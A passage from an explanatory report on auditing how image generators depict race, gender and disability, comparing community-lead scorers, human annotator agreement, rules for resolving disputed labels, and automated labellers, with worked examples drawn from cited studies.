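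One community supplied fewer than 300 ratings, and the researchers call its scorer's performance "unreliable", so at least one of the three results in the bottom row deserves less trust. Scorers trained on even a few ratings did better than untrained Phi-4, but performance kept improving until around 300. A community that wants a dependable scorer probably needs at least that many ratings.

The leads' own judgements also change. Six months after the first round, the lead for the Kenyan blindness organisation rated some of the images again. The two sets of ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The scorer's agreement with the same lead on the test images was only 0.24. The researchers think the lead had become more critical with practice, so a generator's score could fall even if its images stayed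 the same.

The researchers also used the scorers as filters, keeping only images that scored at least 4. Untrained Phi-4 let through 95–100% of the images that the leads had rated 1 or 2. The Community Scorers let through 20–50% of them, while keeping 69–90% of the images that the leads had rated 4 or 5. The Community Scorers could help a company screen its images, but an audit that relied on them alone would still misclassify many images.

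The scores also leave out some of the worst failures. Before the leads saw any images, the researchers tried to replace any that showed deformed bodies, left out the disability, or gave a person with dwarfism pointed ears. They did this to spare the leads distress, which is a good reason, but a generator that often made such images would look better than it should unless auditors reported the number of replacements separately.

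### Whether one person can speak for a community

A Community Scorer learns from one person, the community's lead, and this is the most obvious objection to it. The researchers reply that the lead isn't meant to be a sample of the community. The organisation gives the lead authority to speak for the community, and the lead earns that authority by building consensus first. The Kenyan blindness organisation, which represents more than 3,000 learners, began this process with a workshop for 16 people with vision impairments and consulted more than 50 members over three months.

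This is a good answer to who should decide, because averaging the ratings of outside crowd workers would give the community less control. But it doesn't show that other members would give similar ratings. The members helped choose photographs, but only the lead rated the generated images. The tau values measure only how closely the scorer agrees with the lead, so even a tau of 1 wouldn't show that the lead's ratings represent the community. The researchers could check whether they do by asking, say, 20 members to rate the same 50 images.

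Qadri and colleagues show why it matters who leads. Participants from an oppressed caste described stereotypes of Dalits in detail, while others didn't identify them. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants had much more to say than Indian ones about images that treated India as the whole of South Asia. If an upper-caste Indian had been the only person rating images of Indians, the complaints about Dalit stereotypes might never have appeared in the results.

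A separate lead for Dalits would help, but Qadri and colleagues warn that narrower groups also contain inequalities and can give a false impression of unity. Their participants had to speak English, and the researchers think the sample may have been mostly urban and upper-class. No choice of groups fully solves this problem, but auditors could at least show where members disagree by having several of them rate each image and publishing the spread of their ratings.

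### When the preferred image isn't the accurate one

A community may prefer images that don't match reality. The Kenyan blindness lead would rate highly a respectful picture of a learner using a Braille device in an inclusive classroom, even if the device looked slightly wrong. The community also wanted to see blind people in education and careers, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless. A generator could therefore score well by showing inclusive schools more often than they occur in Kenya.

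The researchers set out to measure "preferred representation", which they define as the way a community wishes to be portrayed. An image can fit this definition without being typical of real life, and communities have good reasons to want images that challenge prejudice. The scores are therefore not evidence of how accurate or typical an image is.

A community's preferences can also exclude some of its own members. Participants in the East Asian audit made 15 complaints about tanned or dark skin, and some objected that a woman looked Southeast Asian. Lan and colleagues count these as complaints about Westernization, partly because they associate mixed features with colonial history. Yet some East Asian women have tanned skin, and a generator that followed these preferences would show fewer of them. Some participants also acknowledged that certain East Asians have narrow, upturned eyes but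 wanted generators to play down this feature or make it prettier. An audit of skin tone could detect the exclusion of tanned women even if the community's own criteria encouraged it.

Singh and colleagues argue that generated pictures of poor Dalits make poverty look like a trait of Dalits, when it results from other castes confining them to certain work. This is their answer to anyone who would defend the pictures as accurate. They write that Dalits make up 77% of India's manual labourers, but the report they cite gives this figure for manual scavengers, who clear human waste by hand.

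Their reply explains why even an accurate picture can do harm. Accuracy also doesn't require a generator to show a Dalit with a broom, because the 77% figure means that most manual scavengers are Dalits, not that most Dalits do this work.

### Why the scores can't be added up

Each Community Scorer has its own standard. Suppose a generator averages 3.8 with the Kenyan blindness scorer and 2.6 with the American dwarfism scorer. It may represent blind Kenyans better than Americans with dwarfism, or the American lead may be stricter. Averaging the two scores doesn't fix this, because a lead who uses the whole scale will have more influence on the ranking of generators than one who mostly gives 3s and 4s.

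The researchers deliberately made a separate scorer for each community because a single standard would erase the differences between communities. This reason is convincing when the question is how to depict one community, and auditors can still use one scorer to compare several generators. Separate scorers are less helpful to a company choosing between a generator that does better for blind Kenyans and one that does better for Americans with dwarfism. They can show the trade-off, but the company has to decide how much weight to give each community. Each additional community would also need its own photographs and ratings, and the researchers say that extending the method to many communities remains an unsolved problem.

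Community Scorers also can't measure how often a group appears, because nearly all their test prompts mention a disability or something associated with it, such as a guide dog. A generator could get a 5 for every picture of "a blind lawyer" and never show a blind person when the prompt is just "a lawyer". It could also get 5s by producing the same good picture repeatedly. The researchers leave measuring variety to other methods.

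## How far people agree on the race and gender they see

Most audits have no community lead to decide what a picture shows, so they rely on annotators seeing the same race and gender in the same face. Agreement alone can't show that a label is right, and a generated person has no identity to check it against. With photographs of real people, researchers can compare what observers see with how the people describe themselves.

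### Race in dating photographs

In *Shades of Race*, Feliciano (2016) asked 29 undergraduates to guess the race of people on the dating website Match.com using only their photographs. The daters lived near Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta or New York and had described themselves as White, Black or Latino, alone or in combination with other groups. At least seven students judged each of the 4,676 profiles, choosing from White, Asian, Latino, Black, "other" (which included mixed race) and "don't know".

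The table shows the average percentage of observers who chose each label.

| How daters identified | Seen as White | Seen as Black | Seen as Latino | Seen as other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Black | 0 | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| Latino | 11 | 5 | 80 | 3 |
| Latino and White | 36 | 2 | 58 | 5 |
| Black and White | 14 | 67 | 15 | 4 |
| Black and Latino | 0 | 77 | 18 | 5 |

Observers recognised Latino daters less reliably than Black or White ones, but an 80% match is still high for a group that has no single appearance. The setting may have raised the match rate. Daters choose their own photographs, and clothes or hairstyles can hint at how they identify. The observers were also students at a Southern California university with many Latino students. Feliciano told them to ignore the profile text but couldn't rule out that some of them read it.

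The results for people of mixed race show that observers can agree on someone's race and still miss how that person identifies. For 74% of the daters who identified as both Black and Latino, at least 60% of observers saw them as Black only. Auditors who tested their labels only by comparing annotators would accept these labels.

When auditors compare perceived race with census data, they can't assume that the mismatch always makes a generator look too White. Taking Latino people for White raises the White share, but observers also took 6% of White daters for Latino, and White people are usually the larger group. Suppose 80% of lawyers identify as White and 20% as Latino, and a generator reproduces those shares exactly. If annotators saw the generated lawyers as Feliciano's students saw the daters, they would label about 76% White and 21% Latino. The audit would understate the White share,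 while the two kinds of mismatch would nearly cancel out for Latino lawyers.

### What observers go by

Skin colour had by far the strongest effect on the race that Feliciano's students saw. The students matched each dater's skin to one of ten pictures of hands, and Feliciano grouped the average ratings into light, medium and dark. After adjusting for the dater's age, gender and other features, she estimated how each skin colour changed the chance that most observers would choose a given racial label.

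| Compared with light skin | Seen as White | Seen as Black | Seen as Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium skin | −34 points | +8 points | +24 points |
| Dark skin | −50 points | +76 points | −23 points |

Other features mattered less, and nose shape had almost no effect. But unusual combinations of features caused a lot of disagreement. For daters with light skin, full lips and braided or kinky hair, the model gave a 74% chance that observers would fail to agree on White, Black or Latino. This estimate probably rests on few people, since only about 3% of all daters had hair that observers agreed was braided or kinky.

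The effect of skin colour may also be partly circular, because the same students judged both skin colour and race. Feliciano acknowledges that one judgement may have influenced the other.

In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues (2011) asked observers what they based their judgments of race on. They used 1,919 patient records from an orthodontist in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Eight students and staff from a university anthropology department labelled the patients' race, with at least two observers per record. They saw patients' names and addresses as well as their photographs. The records didn't say how patients identified, so the study measures only agreement between observers.

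For the 1,521 patients to whom each observer assigned a single race, Cohen's kappa was 0.98 for African American, 0.92 for European American, 0.89 for Asian American, 0.87 for Hispanic American and 0.85 for Native American. Each value measures agreement on whether a patient belonged to that group. When one observer chose Native American, the other chose Hispanic in 21% of cases. Edgar and colleagues explain that Hispanic New Mexicans descend almost entirely from Native Americans and Europeans, so these groups often look alike.

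The kappa for Hispanic patients is far above the 0.46 for Hispanic faces in the University of Virginia audit. Names probably explain part of this gap. Observers marked which clues had helped them, and pairs often agreed that the name was useful for Hispanic and Asian patients. A surname such as Chávez can lead observers to classify a patient as Hispanic when the face alone is ambiguous. This is another reason not to show annotators prompts that contain surnames.

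Pairs of observers agreed that skin colour was a useful clue mainly when they labelled a patient European American. Edgar and colleagues conclude that light skin indicated this group, while darker shades could belong to any of the others, which fits Feliciano's finding that light skin is associated with being seen as White. Edgar and colleagues also call skin colour an unreliable clue for African Americans. This seems to contradict Feliciano's results, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from 48 patients, and six of the eight observers ticked skin colour for at least 95% of their records whatever the patient's race, which leaves little variation to analyse.

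### Whether the observer's background matters

Feliciano's model suggests that men and women see race differently. It predicts that a photograph judged only by men would have an 18% chance of a White label and a 45% chance of a Latino one, compared with 34% and 20% for a photograph judged only by women. These predictions extend a trend far beyond the data, because at least seven students judged each photograph and only five of the 29 students were men, so no photograph had only male judges.

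The same problem affects her results for observers' race. The model predicts that the chance of an ambiguous or mixed label would rise from 8% with no Black observers to 19% if 60% of the observers were Black. Only two of the students were Black, so they never made up more than 29% of the people judging a photograph, and Feliciano therefore advises caution. She found no clear sign that observers favoured their own group, and the chance of a Black label hardly changed with the observers' race.

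Edgar and colleagues report no difference between their observers' choices of race (p = 1.00), but their test could hardly have found one. It compared each observer's average share across the race categories, and these averages must be equal because every observer's shares add up to 100%. Individual observers labelled between 45% and 91% of their patients European American. They looked at different records, so this range doesn't prove that they saw race differently, but the study can't rule it out. The study also provides little evidence of how observers from other groups would have answered, since seven of the eight identified as European American and the eighth as both African American and European American.

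### Agreement on generated images

In 2022, Fraser and colleagues labelled 408 images from each of three generators. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking for diversity changes how generators show athletes, CEOs, nurses, software engineers and teachers. Their annotators labelled about 500 images from five generators, including DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4.

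The most recent figures come from *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to adjust a generator's internal signals so that it shows each group about equally often. To check the software that measured the results, two people from the researchers' lab labelled 600 images of workers such as nurses and CEOs: 200 for gender, 200 for race and 200 for eyeglasses. Half the images came from ordinary generators and half from adjusted ones, and the annotators didn't know which were which.

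| Study | Annotators | Options for race | Kappa for race | Kappa for gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | 3 | None (lighter, in-between or darker skin) | 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Raza and colleagues | 4, at least 2 per image | Asian, Black, White | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Gaintseva and colleagues | 2 | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Latino | 0.71 and 0.73 | 0.98 and 1.00 |

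In all three studies, annotators agreed more on gender than on race or skin colour. In the EquiSteer study, they agreed about as much on gender as on whether a person was wearing eyeglasses. The agreement values for race are close to the 0.79 measured between the two people who checked labels for the Virginia audit.

Agreement also depended on image quality. In Fraser and colleagues' study, agreement on every trait was lowest for Stable Diffusion, whose pictures looked the least like photographs. Some pictures had no usable information because the figure faced away, was hidden behind an object or had purple skin.

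### Why these kappas are hard to compare

The table is not enough to conclude that annotators find three races about as hard to tell apart as five, partly because of sample size. Gaintseva and colleagues had about 100 race images per generator, so a kappa of 0.71 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.11. The studies' values for race differ by less than that.

The options offered to annotators also change the result. Raza and colleagues left labels such as Latino and Middle Eastern out of their results because these were rare, though Latino causes the most trouble elsewhere. Gaintseva and colleagues allowed "uncertain" as an answer. Their annotators agreed on 78.7% of one set of 100 race images. All 100 images would give a whole-number percentage, so the calculation must have left some out, probably those that an annotator had marked uncertain. If so, the kappa describes only the images that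 both people felt able to label. In the orthodontic records, for example, the high kappas cover only patients to whom both observers gave a single race. When at least one observer chose several races, overall agreement was only 66%.

Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. Fraser and colleagues labelled their own images, and Gaintseva and colleagues used two people from one lab. Members of the public would probably agree less often than such similar annotators, so a difference in agreement between two studies may come from the annotators rather than the images.

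Generated faces may also be easier to label than real ones because they are more stereotyped. Gaintseva and colleagues' method pushes an image towards whatever the generator associates with a word such as "Indian", so the result may look more typical than most Indian people do. Many real faces don't match a type, such as those of the mixed-race daters whose race observers found hardest to identify. In Raza and colleagues' study, annotators agreed even more on whether an image fitted the stereotype for its job (a kappa of 0.88) than on gender, although the study's examples of stereotypes, male CEOs and female nurses, are defined by gender.

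Finally, kappa depends on how common each group is, and Gaintseva and colleagues' figures show by how much. For the generator with 78.7% agreement, the annotators labelled 68% of people White before the adjustment and 16% after it. The table shows what kappa would be, given the shares of all five races, if the annotators had agreed on 78.7% of each kind of image.

| Images | White share | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
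|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generator | 68% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Adjusted generator | 16% | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Both together | 42% | 0.26 | 0.71 |

The last row matches the value the researchers report. But auditors usually study ordinary generators, whose images would give a kappa of only about 0.57 at the same raw agreement. The annotators may have agreed more often on the ordinary images, since most showed White people, but the published figures don't separate the two kinds of images. If a study publishes raw agreement and the share of each label, readers can check how much of its kappa comes from the mix of faces.

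### Five ways to handle disagreement

Fraser and colleagues turned labels into numbers and averaged them, giving each annotator equal weight. If two people called someone's skin darker (+1) and one called it in-between (0), the image scored 0.67. The average preserves some of the disagreement, but different sets of labels can produce the same score. A figure that one annotator sees as a man, another as a woman and a third as gender neutral gets the same average as one that all three see as gender neutral. Racial categories have no natural order, so they can't be averaged this way, but an auditor can split an image between labels, such as two thirds Latino and one third White.

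**Taking a majority.** Feliciano gave a dater a race only if at least 60% of observers chose it, and many audits accept two votes out of three. A majority gives one clear label but can turn a weak tendency into a strong result. If 60% of people see each of 100 faces as White and 40% see it as Latino, majority voting would label about 65 of the faces White with three annotators per face, and about 98 with 101 annotators. Adding annotators would make the result look more certain while moving it further from what viewers see. Dividing each face between the two labels in proportion to its votes would give an average of 60 White and 40 Latino, however many people took part.

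Raza and colleagues had at least two people review each image and discuss any differences until they agreed. Discussion can fix slips, such as a missed beard or a wrong click, but it can also favour whoever is more confident or senior. The final labels also don't show which images the reviewers disagreed on. Auditors who use this method should calculate kappa from the labels people gave before the discussion.

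In *Analyzing Quality, Bias, and Performance in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Masrourisaadat, Sedaghatkish and colleagues (2024) had five people label images from older generators, with "uncertain" as an option. Gender was uncertain in 30% of Stable Diffusion images and race in 47%. For DALL-E Mini, a small early generator, the figures were 80% and 66%. The researchers then recalculated the shares of each gender and race without the uncertain images.

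Excluding the uncertain 80% of images affects the result a great deal. Annotators labelled 6% of DALL-E Mini's images female and 14% male, which become 30% and 70% after the exclusion. The male share would be 14% if viewers had seen women in all the uncertain images, and 94% if they had seen men. Many of those images were probably too blurred for either label, but the 70% figure is based on only a fifth of the generator's images.

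In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each of five versions of the generator, three annotators labelled 100 images for each of five occupations, choosing male, female or unsure. If anyone was unsure or the annotators disagreed, the researchers generated new images until all three agreed.

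Replacing the disputed images gives a full set of 100 with perfect agreement. On average, each group's share is the same as if the researchers had dropped the disputed images, because the replacements come from the same generator and must pass the same test. But the full set hides the disagreement unless the researchers also report how many images they replaced.

Replacing ambiguous figures is especially risky when testing a method meant to reduce bias. Gaintseva and colleagues found that simple ways of pushing a generator towards another gender can produce figures with a mixture of male and female features. If a method often produced such figures, replacing them all would hide the failure. Lian and colleagues report human labels equivalent to an average gender split of about 91 to 9 before their method and 70 to 30 after it, but these splits include only figures whose gender all three annotators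 agreed on.

### When dropping images removes mostly one group

People disagree more about some groups than others, so leaving out disputed images can change the results. Under Feliciano's 60% rule, 10.6% of Latino daters fell into the mixed or ambiguous category, compared with 5.9% of White daters and 1.2% of Black daters. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, dropping that category would remove more Latino people than White and Black people combined.

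The effect can be much larger when annotators must all agree. In an invented example, three annotators label 100 generated images of lawyers. They all label 60 as White, 15 as Black and 5 as Latino. Of the other 20, 16 get two votes for Latino and one for White, and 4 get two votes for White and one for Latino. The reference distribution is 65% White, 15% Black and 20% Latino.

| Rule | White | Black | Latino | TVD from reference |
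|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64% | 15% | 21% | 0.01 |
| Split the disputed labels | 68% | 15% | 17% | 0.03 |
| Drop the disputed images | 75% | 19% | 6% | 0.14 |

The generator looks almost perfect if the auditor takes a majority vote, but badly biased against Latino people if the auditor drops disputed images. Dropping them removes 16 of the 21 lawyers whom most annotators saw as Latino. It also raises the Black share, although nobody disagreed about the Black lawyers. If annotators settled disputes by discussion, the Latino share could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on who persuaded whom.

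Raza and colleagues' percentages may leave out some of the images they generated. They made ten images for each combination of generator, job and type of prompt, then calculated percentages among Asian, Black and White people only. When they asked the generator FLUX for diverse nurses, they reported 17% Asian and 83% White. Ten images can't produce those percentages, but one Asian and five White nurses would, so four images seem to be missing. If annotators had labelled some of those four Latino or Middle Eastern, the calculation would have removed the diversity that the prompt asked for. Publishing the number of images behind each percentage would settle the question.

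### Error or information

Whether auditors should resolve a disagreement depends on what caused it. If an annotator clicked the wrong button, a majority vote can help, but if the face is ambiguous, there may be nothing to correct. An audit of generated images tries to record what viewers would see, so if 60% of viewers would see a White man and 40% a Latino man, that split is the right answer for that image.

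Feliciano's results suggest that much disagreement depends on the face being labeled. Careless clicking should affect all photographs about equally, but only about 1% of Black daters ended up in the mixed or ambiguous category, compared with 30% of daters who identified as both Latino and White. Agreement was also less likely when a face had a combination of features that didn't match a familiar type. This is strong evidence against treating all disputed labels as mistakes, although it doesn't show that every one is informative.

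A third possibility is that two annotators see the same features but apply the categories differently. One may call anyone with brown skin and dark hair Latino, while the other uses the label only when nothing else fits. Even if both were careful and consistent, they would disagree on the same kind of face every time.

Auditors could tell these causes apart by mixing some very clear faces into the task and asking the same people to label the images again a month later, without showing them their first answers. The table shows the results to expect.

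| Cause of disagreement | On clear faces | When the same person labels again |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Mistakes appear here too | Answers change on all kinds of face |
| An ambiguous face | Annotators agree | Answers change mainly on the disputed faces |
| Different ideas of the categories | Annotators agree | Each person mostly repeats the earlier answer |

Suppose annotators A and B disagree on 20 of 100 faces, then label the faces again. If both repeat their earlier labels on 19 of the 20, they probably use the categories differently. A clearer definition might lead them to agree, or the public may be divided in the same way. If both change their labels on about half of the 20 but on none of the clear faces, those 20 faces are probably ambiguous.

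Two annotators are too few to measure how ambiguous a face is. If viewers split evenly between seeing a face as White and seeing it as Latino, two randomly chosen annotators would still agree half the time. With three annotators, a rule that accepts only unanimous labels would still record a quarter of such faces as clear. With 20, the labels for such a face would look very different from those for a face that nearly everyone sees as White.

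Labelling every image 20 times would be expensive, but auditors could do it for a random sample. A sample of 100 images would take 2,000 labels, fewer than Feliciano's students produced. The sample has to include the images that annotators find difficult. Recording "I can't see the face" separately from "this person could be either" would also help distinguish bad pictures from people whom viewers see in different ways. If the annotators came from several backgrounds, auditors could check whether their labels differed by background and publish the shares of each label for every group alongside the total.

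## Whether software can replace human annotators

The Virginia audit generated 15,000 images per model, so collecting 20 human labels for each image would require 300,000 labels per model. Large audits therefore use automated labellers, which are far cheaper, but someone still has to show that the automated labels match what viewers see.

### Where the software gets its categories

A face classifier learns from labelled photographs and returns a score for each category in those labels. FairFace's classifier has seven race categories because its training photographs had seven race labels. An auditor can merge categories, such as East Asian and Southeast Asian, but can't add a new one without more labelled photographs.

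A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question, so the auditor can put any list of groups in the question, as the Virginia audit did when it gave Gemini five. But the auditor usually doesn't define "Latino" or show the model any examples, so the answer depends on what the model learned to associate with the word from its training data.

A model's answer can also depend on how the auditor phrases the question. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five small vision-language models about the personalities of people in 5,010 photographs. They phrased each question five ways, such as "Is the person in the image brave?" and "Does the person look brave?". The probability of a "yes" differed significantly between phrasings. Race labels may vary less, because a photograph shows more about someone's apparent race than about whether they are brave.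 Auditors can easily check this by relabelling a few hundred images with a reworded question.

### Four datasets with the same race labels

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether the same race labels mean the same thing in different face datasets. They took four datasets whose faces were labeled White, Black, Asian or South Asian, and trained the same type of classifier on each. They reasoned that each classifier would learn the rules its dataset's annotators had followed. The table shows how often each classifier matched the labels in each dataset.

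| Trained on | Tested on BFW | Tested on FairFace | Tested on LAOFIW | Tested on RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| FairFace | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| LAOFIW | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| RFW | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% |

The datasets clearly have a lot in common, but two audits that used different classifiers could get different results from the same images.

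The classifiers might disagree because the annotators followed different rules, or because each dataset lacked some types of face. To find out which, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset usually agreed with one another more than those trained on different datasets, despite having much less data. They conclude that the annotators' rules conflict, but the evidence is fairly weak, because the three parts of a dataset also lack the same types of face, and that alone could make their classifiers agree.

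The four original classifiers agreed most on faces labelled Black (average kappa 0.78) and Asian (0.73), and less on those labelled South Asian (0.65) and White (0.62). Khan and Fu then collected 27 to 49 photographs from each of eight ethnic groups, with two groups for each race label.

| Race label tied to the region | Group with more agreement | Kappa | Group with less agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
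| Asian | Korean | 0.96 | Filipino | 0.47 |
| White | Icelandic | 0.94 | Sardinian | 0.49 |
| Black | Gambian | 0.89 | Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| South Asian | Bengali | 0.70 | Balochi | 0.35 |

These kappas probably use a fixed level of chance agreement, because ordinary Fleiss' kappa would be near zero if almost every Korean face got the same label. If chance agreement was 25%, two classifiers agreed on about 97% of Korean faces and 51% of Balochi faces.

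Khan and Fu argue that the datasets encode stereotypes. On this view, the classifiers agree about Black faces because the Black category in all four datasets is narrow, perhaps based on Americans of West and Central African descent. The high agreement on Black faces isn't strong evidence by itself, because the students who judged dating photographs also agreed about nearly all Black daters. The drop from Gambian to Ethiopian faces is better evidence, though the samples are small. It also matters more for audits, because if a generator showed many Ethiopian-looking lawyers, the share recorded as Black could depend on which dataset was used to train the audit's classifier.

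### Software that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other

Newer classifiers can learn from labels that other software produced. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* labels about 200 million pictures of people in a collection that developers have used to train image models. That is too many for people to label, so the researchers built their classifier's training set automatically.

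The researchers first searched the captions for country names and words such as "Hispanic", and took a million pictures of people for each of seven race and ethnicity categories. Three vision-language models then labelled every picture, and the researchers kept only those for which all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. This left 33.5% of the candidates for the Black category but only 2.7% for the Latino category. They trained a classifier on 20,000 pictures from each category and another 20,000 that all three models had called "unclear".

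The classifier matched 87% of the labels on pictures held back from training. It did slightly better on Latino people than on White people, although human annotators usually find Latino faces among the hardest to classify. This is probably because the test included only Latino people who looked typical enough for three models to label them Latino.

A comparison with people gave a more realistic result. Two annotators labelled 648 pictures, and Cohen's kappa for race was 0.654 between the two annotators and averaged 0.638 between each annotator and the classifier. The annotators and the classifier also tended to confuse the same groups, often disagreeing about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The two annotators also disagreed fairly often over whether someone was Black or Latino, and over whether someone was Middle Eastern or South Asian.

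By this measure, the classifier is about as good as a third annotator, so its labels are useful but no more certain than a person's. If two people disagree about a quarter of the faces, software can match at most one of them on each of those faces, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 87.5%. The researchers also warn that automatic labels reproduce people's biases and can make them look like objective facts.

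Software can hide uncertainty that several annotators would reveal. Software that has learned the majority view will give each disputed face a single label, as a majority vote does. Many classifiers give a probability for each label, which an auditor could add up instead of counting labels. This would work only if a probability of 0.6 meant that about 60% of people would choose the label. A classifier trained only on pictures that three models agreed about has had little chance to learn how people disagree about the others.

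The "unclear" label lets the classifier avoid some guesses. The classifier used it for more than half of the people in the collection, many of whom were small, blurred or partly hidden, and used it more often than the annotators did. But it labeled White people "unclear" more often than other groups, so dropping the pictures with that label would lower the White share.

The classifier never confused men with women in the comparison with annotators. However, it sometimes assigned a gender, apparently based on clothing, to people whose bodies were mostly hidden and whom the annotators had marked "unclear".

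### High agreement on images that nearly all look alike

An automated labeller can look reliable simply because a generator is biased. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) tested a way to make a generator's images more varied. For images of firefighters, they steered the generator away from terms such as "caucasian" and "blonde". Two people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old, labelled the race of 200 firefighters from the ordinary generator and 200 from the adjusted one.

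| Firefighter images | The two people | GPT-4o and person 1 | GPT-4o and person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generator | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Adjusted generator | 74% | 63% | 59% |

On the ordinary images, 88.5% of the human labels were "white", so a program that always answered "white" would have scored nearly as well as GPT-4o, which seems to match human performance there. On the more varied images, agreement fell for both people and software, and GPT-4o did much worse than a second person. Disagreement among the people can't fully explain this, because software could still have agreed with them on up to 87% of the images on average.

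Kupssinskü and colleagues write that GPT-4o was not significantly different from either person in any of their tests, but their own results show large and significant differences for the varied firefighters. Their test also compares only the total number of labels in each category, so two labellers could pass it while disagreeing about most of the images.

These results suggest that a labeller checked on last year's mostly White images may be much less accurate on this year's. If so, anyone tracking a generator over time will measure the change in the labeller's errors along with any change in the images.

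### Correcting a share for labelling errors

If auditors know how often a labeller makes mistakes, they can correct the shares it produces. Suppose it finds a group at rate s, meaning that it correctly labels a proportion s of the people in the group, and wrongly assigns other people to the group at rate f. If the group's true share is p, then

observed share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

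p = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a labeller says that 22% of generated lawyers are Latino, and s is 0.7.

| Rate of wrongly labelling others as Latino (f) | Corrected Latino share |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% |
| 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.15 | 13% |

Suppose 20 of 100 lawyers are Latino, and f, the share of non-Latino people the software labels as Latino, is 0.10. If the software correctly labels 14 of the 20 Latino lawyers and wrongly labels 8 of the other 80 as Latino, it counts 22, which is close to the true number because the errors nearly cancel out. But a small change in f can change the estimated share a lot, because there are usually many more people outside a group than in it.

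Auditors have to estimate s and f from a sample that people have labelled. If the software wrongly calls 20 of 200 non-Latino people Latino, f is probably between 6% and 14%, and the corrected share could be anywhere from 14% to 25%. Estimating s is even harder for a rare group. If 2% of the people a generator depicts are Black, a random sample of 300 will include only about six.

The error rates also change with the mix of people. If a labeller calls 15% of White people and 1% of Black people Latino, f is 8% when the non-Latino people are half White and half Black, but 15% when they are all White. Auditors therefore shouldn't apply an f measured on one generator's images to another's. With more than two groups, it is safer to measure how often the labeller mistakes each group for each of the others, and correct all the shares together.

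For generated faces, a "correct" label can only mean the one most annotators would choose. The formula estimates the share of images a majority would call Latino, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about who is Latino. If auditors leave disputed faces out of the sample, the software will look more accurate than it is on the full set of images.

### When the list becomes a training target

Developers can also use automatic labels to change a generator. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (July 2026), Onoda, Parmas and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to show a balance of five perceived races: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the high-reward ones more likely.

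For each prompt, the generator made 16 images, and CLIP scored how well each image matched each race. The reward for a set of images was

reward = Σ (highest score for race d among the images)

where the sum runs over the five races. A second image of a White person adds little if the set already has a clear one, while the first image of a Black person adds a lot. If every image clearly belonged to one race, the reward would simply count the races present. Five images would include 1.9 races on average from a generator whose people were 80% White and 5% from each other group, and 3.4 from a generator with equal shares. The highest average reward comes from equal shares.

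The researchers tested the trained generator on 200 occupations with 16 images each. Besides CLIP, they used two labellers not used in the training: FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. The table shows their results converted to TVD from equal shares of the five races.

| Labels from | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.57 | 0.28 |
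| FairFace | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Only images where all three agree | 0.57 | 0.24 |

The improvement is clear with all three labellers, so the generator didn't just learn to exploit CLIP's mistakes. The last row also makes it unlikely that the gain came only from images the labellers disagreed about. However, that check leaves out most of the images that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino, because all three labellers agreed on only 14–26% of them, compared with 53–80% of those it labelled White, Black or Asian. No people checked the labels, and Onoda and colleagues leave that for future work.

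CLIP labelled 212 of 500 White faces from the FairFace photograph collection as Latino. At that rate, if a generator showed only White people, CLIP would label 42% of them as Latino. The researchers therefore advise against drawing conclusions from CLIP's White or Latino results alone.

Overall balance can also hide skewed results for individual prompts. After training, all five races appeared in only 19% of the 16-image batches, up from 9%. If every prompt produced the five races in equal shares, all five would appear in 86% of batches. An auditor who pooled images of lawyers and farm workers could miss that the generator still showed different races in different jobs.

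Onoda and colleagues didn't measure results for Middle Eastern, Indigenous or multiracial people. FairFace has a Middle Eastern category, but they dropped its score and rescaled the rest. If FairFace rated a face 60% Middle Eastern, 25% White and 15% Latino, they would record it as 62.5% White and 37.5% Latino. Middle Eastern people could disappear from the generator's images without an auditor noticing any change in the results.

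Training could also cause such a disappearance. A face that is clearly Middle Eastern, or that looks both Black and Asian, probably wouldn't get the highest score for any of the five races, so it would earn little reward. The reward favours faces that CLIP scores as typical of one listed group, and replacing any other face with one of these could earn more. The training also included a penalty for moving too far from the original generator, which may have limited this effect. Adding a Middle Eastern category would help Middle Eastern people, as the researchers suggest, but mixed-race faces will earn less reward under any list of single races.

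Leaving a group off the list does more harm in training than in an audit. An audit with that list doesn't measure how often the generator shows the group, but training with it can make the generator show the group less.

Auditors should also avoid the labeller that a developer used for training. When Onoda and colleagues increased the size of the image sets they rewarded beyond five, measured balance kept improving under CLIP, their training labeller, but not under the two independent labellers. An audit that used CLIP would have recorded this as progress.

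### Labelling people in video

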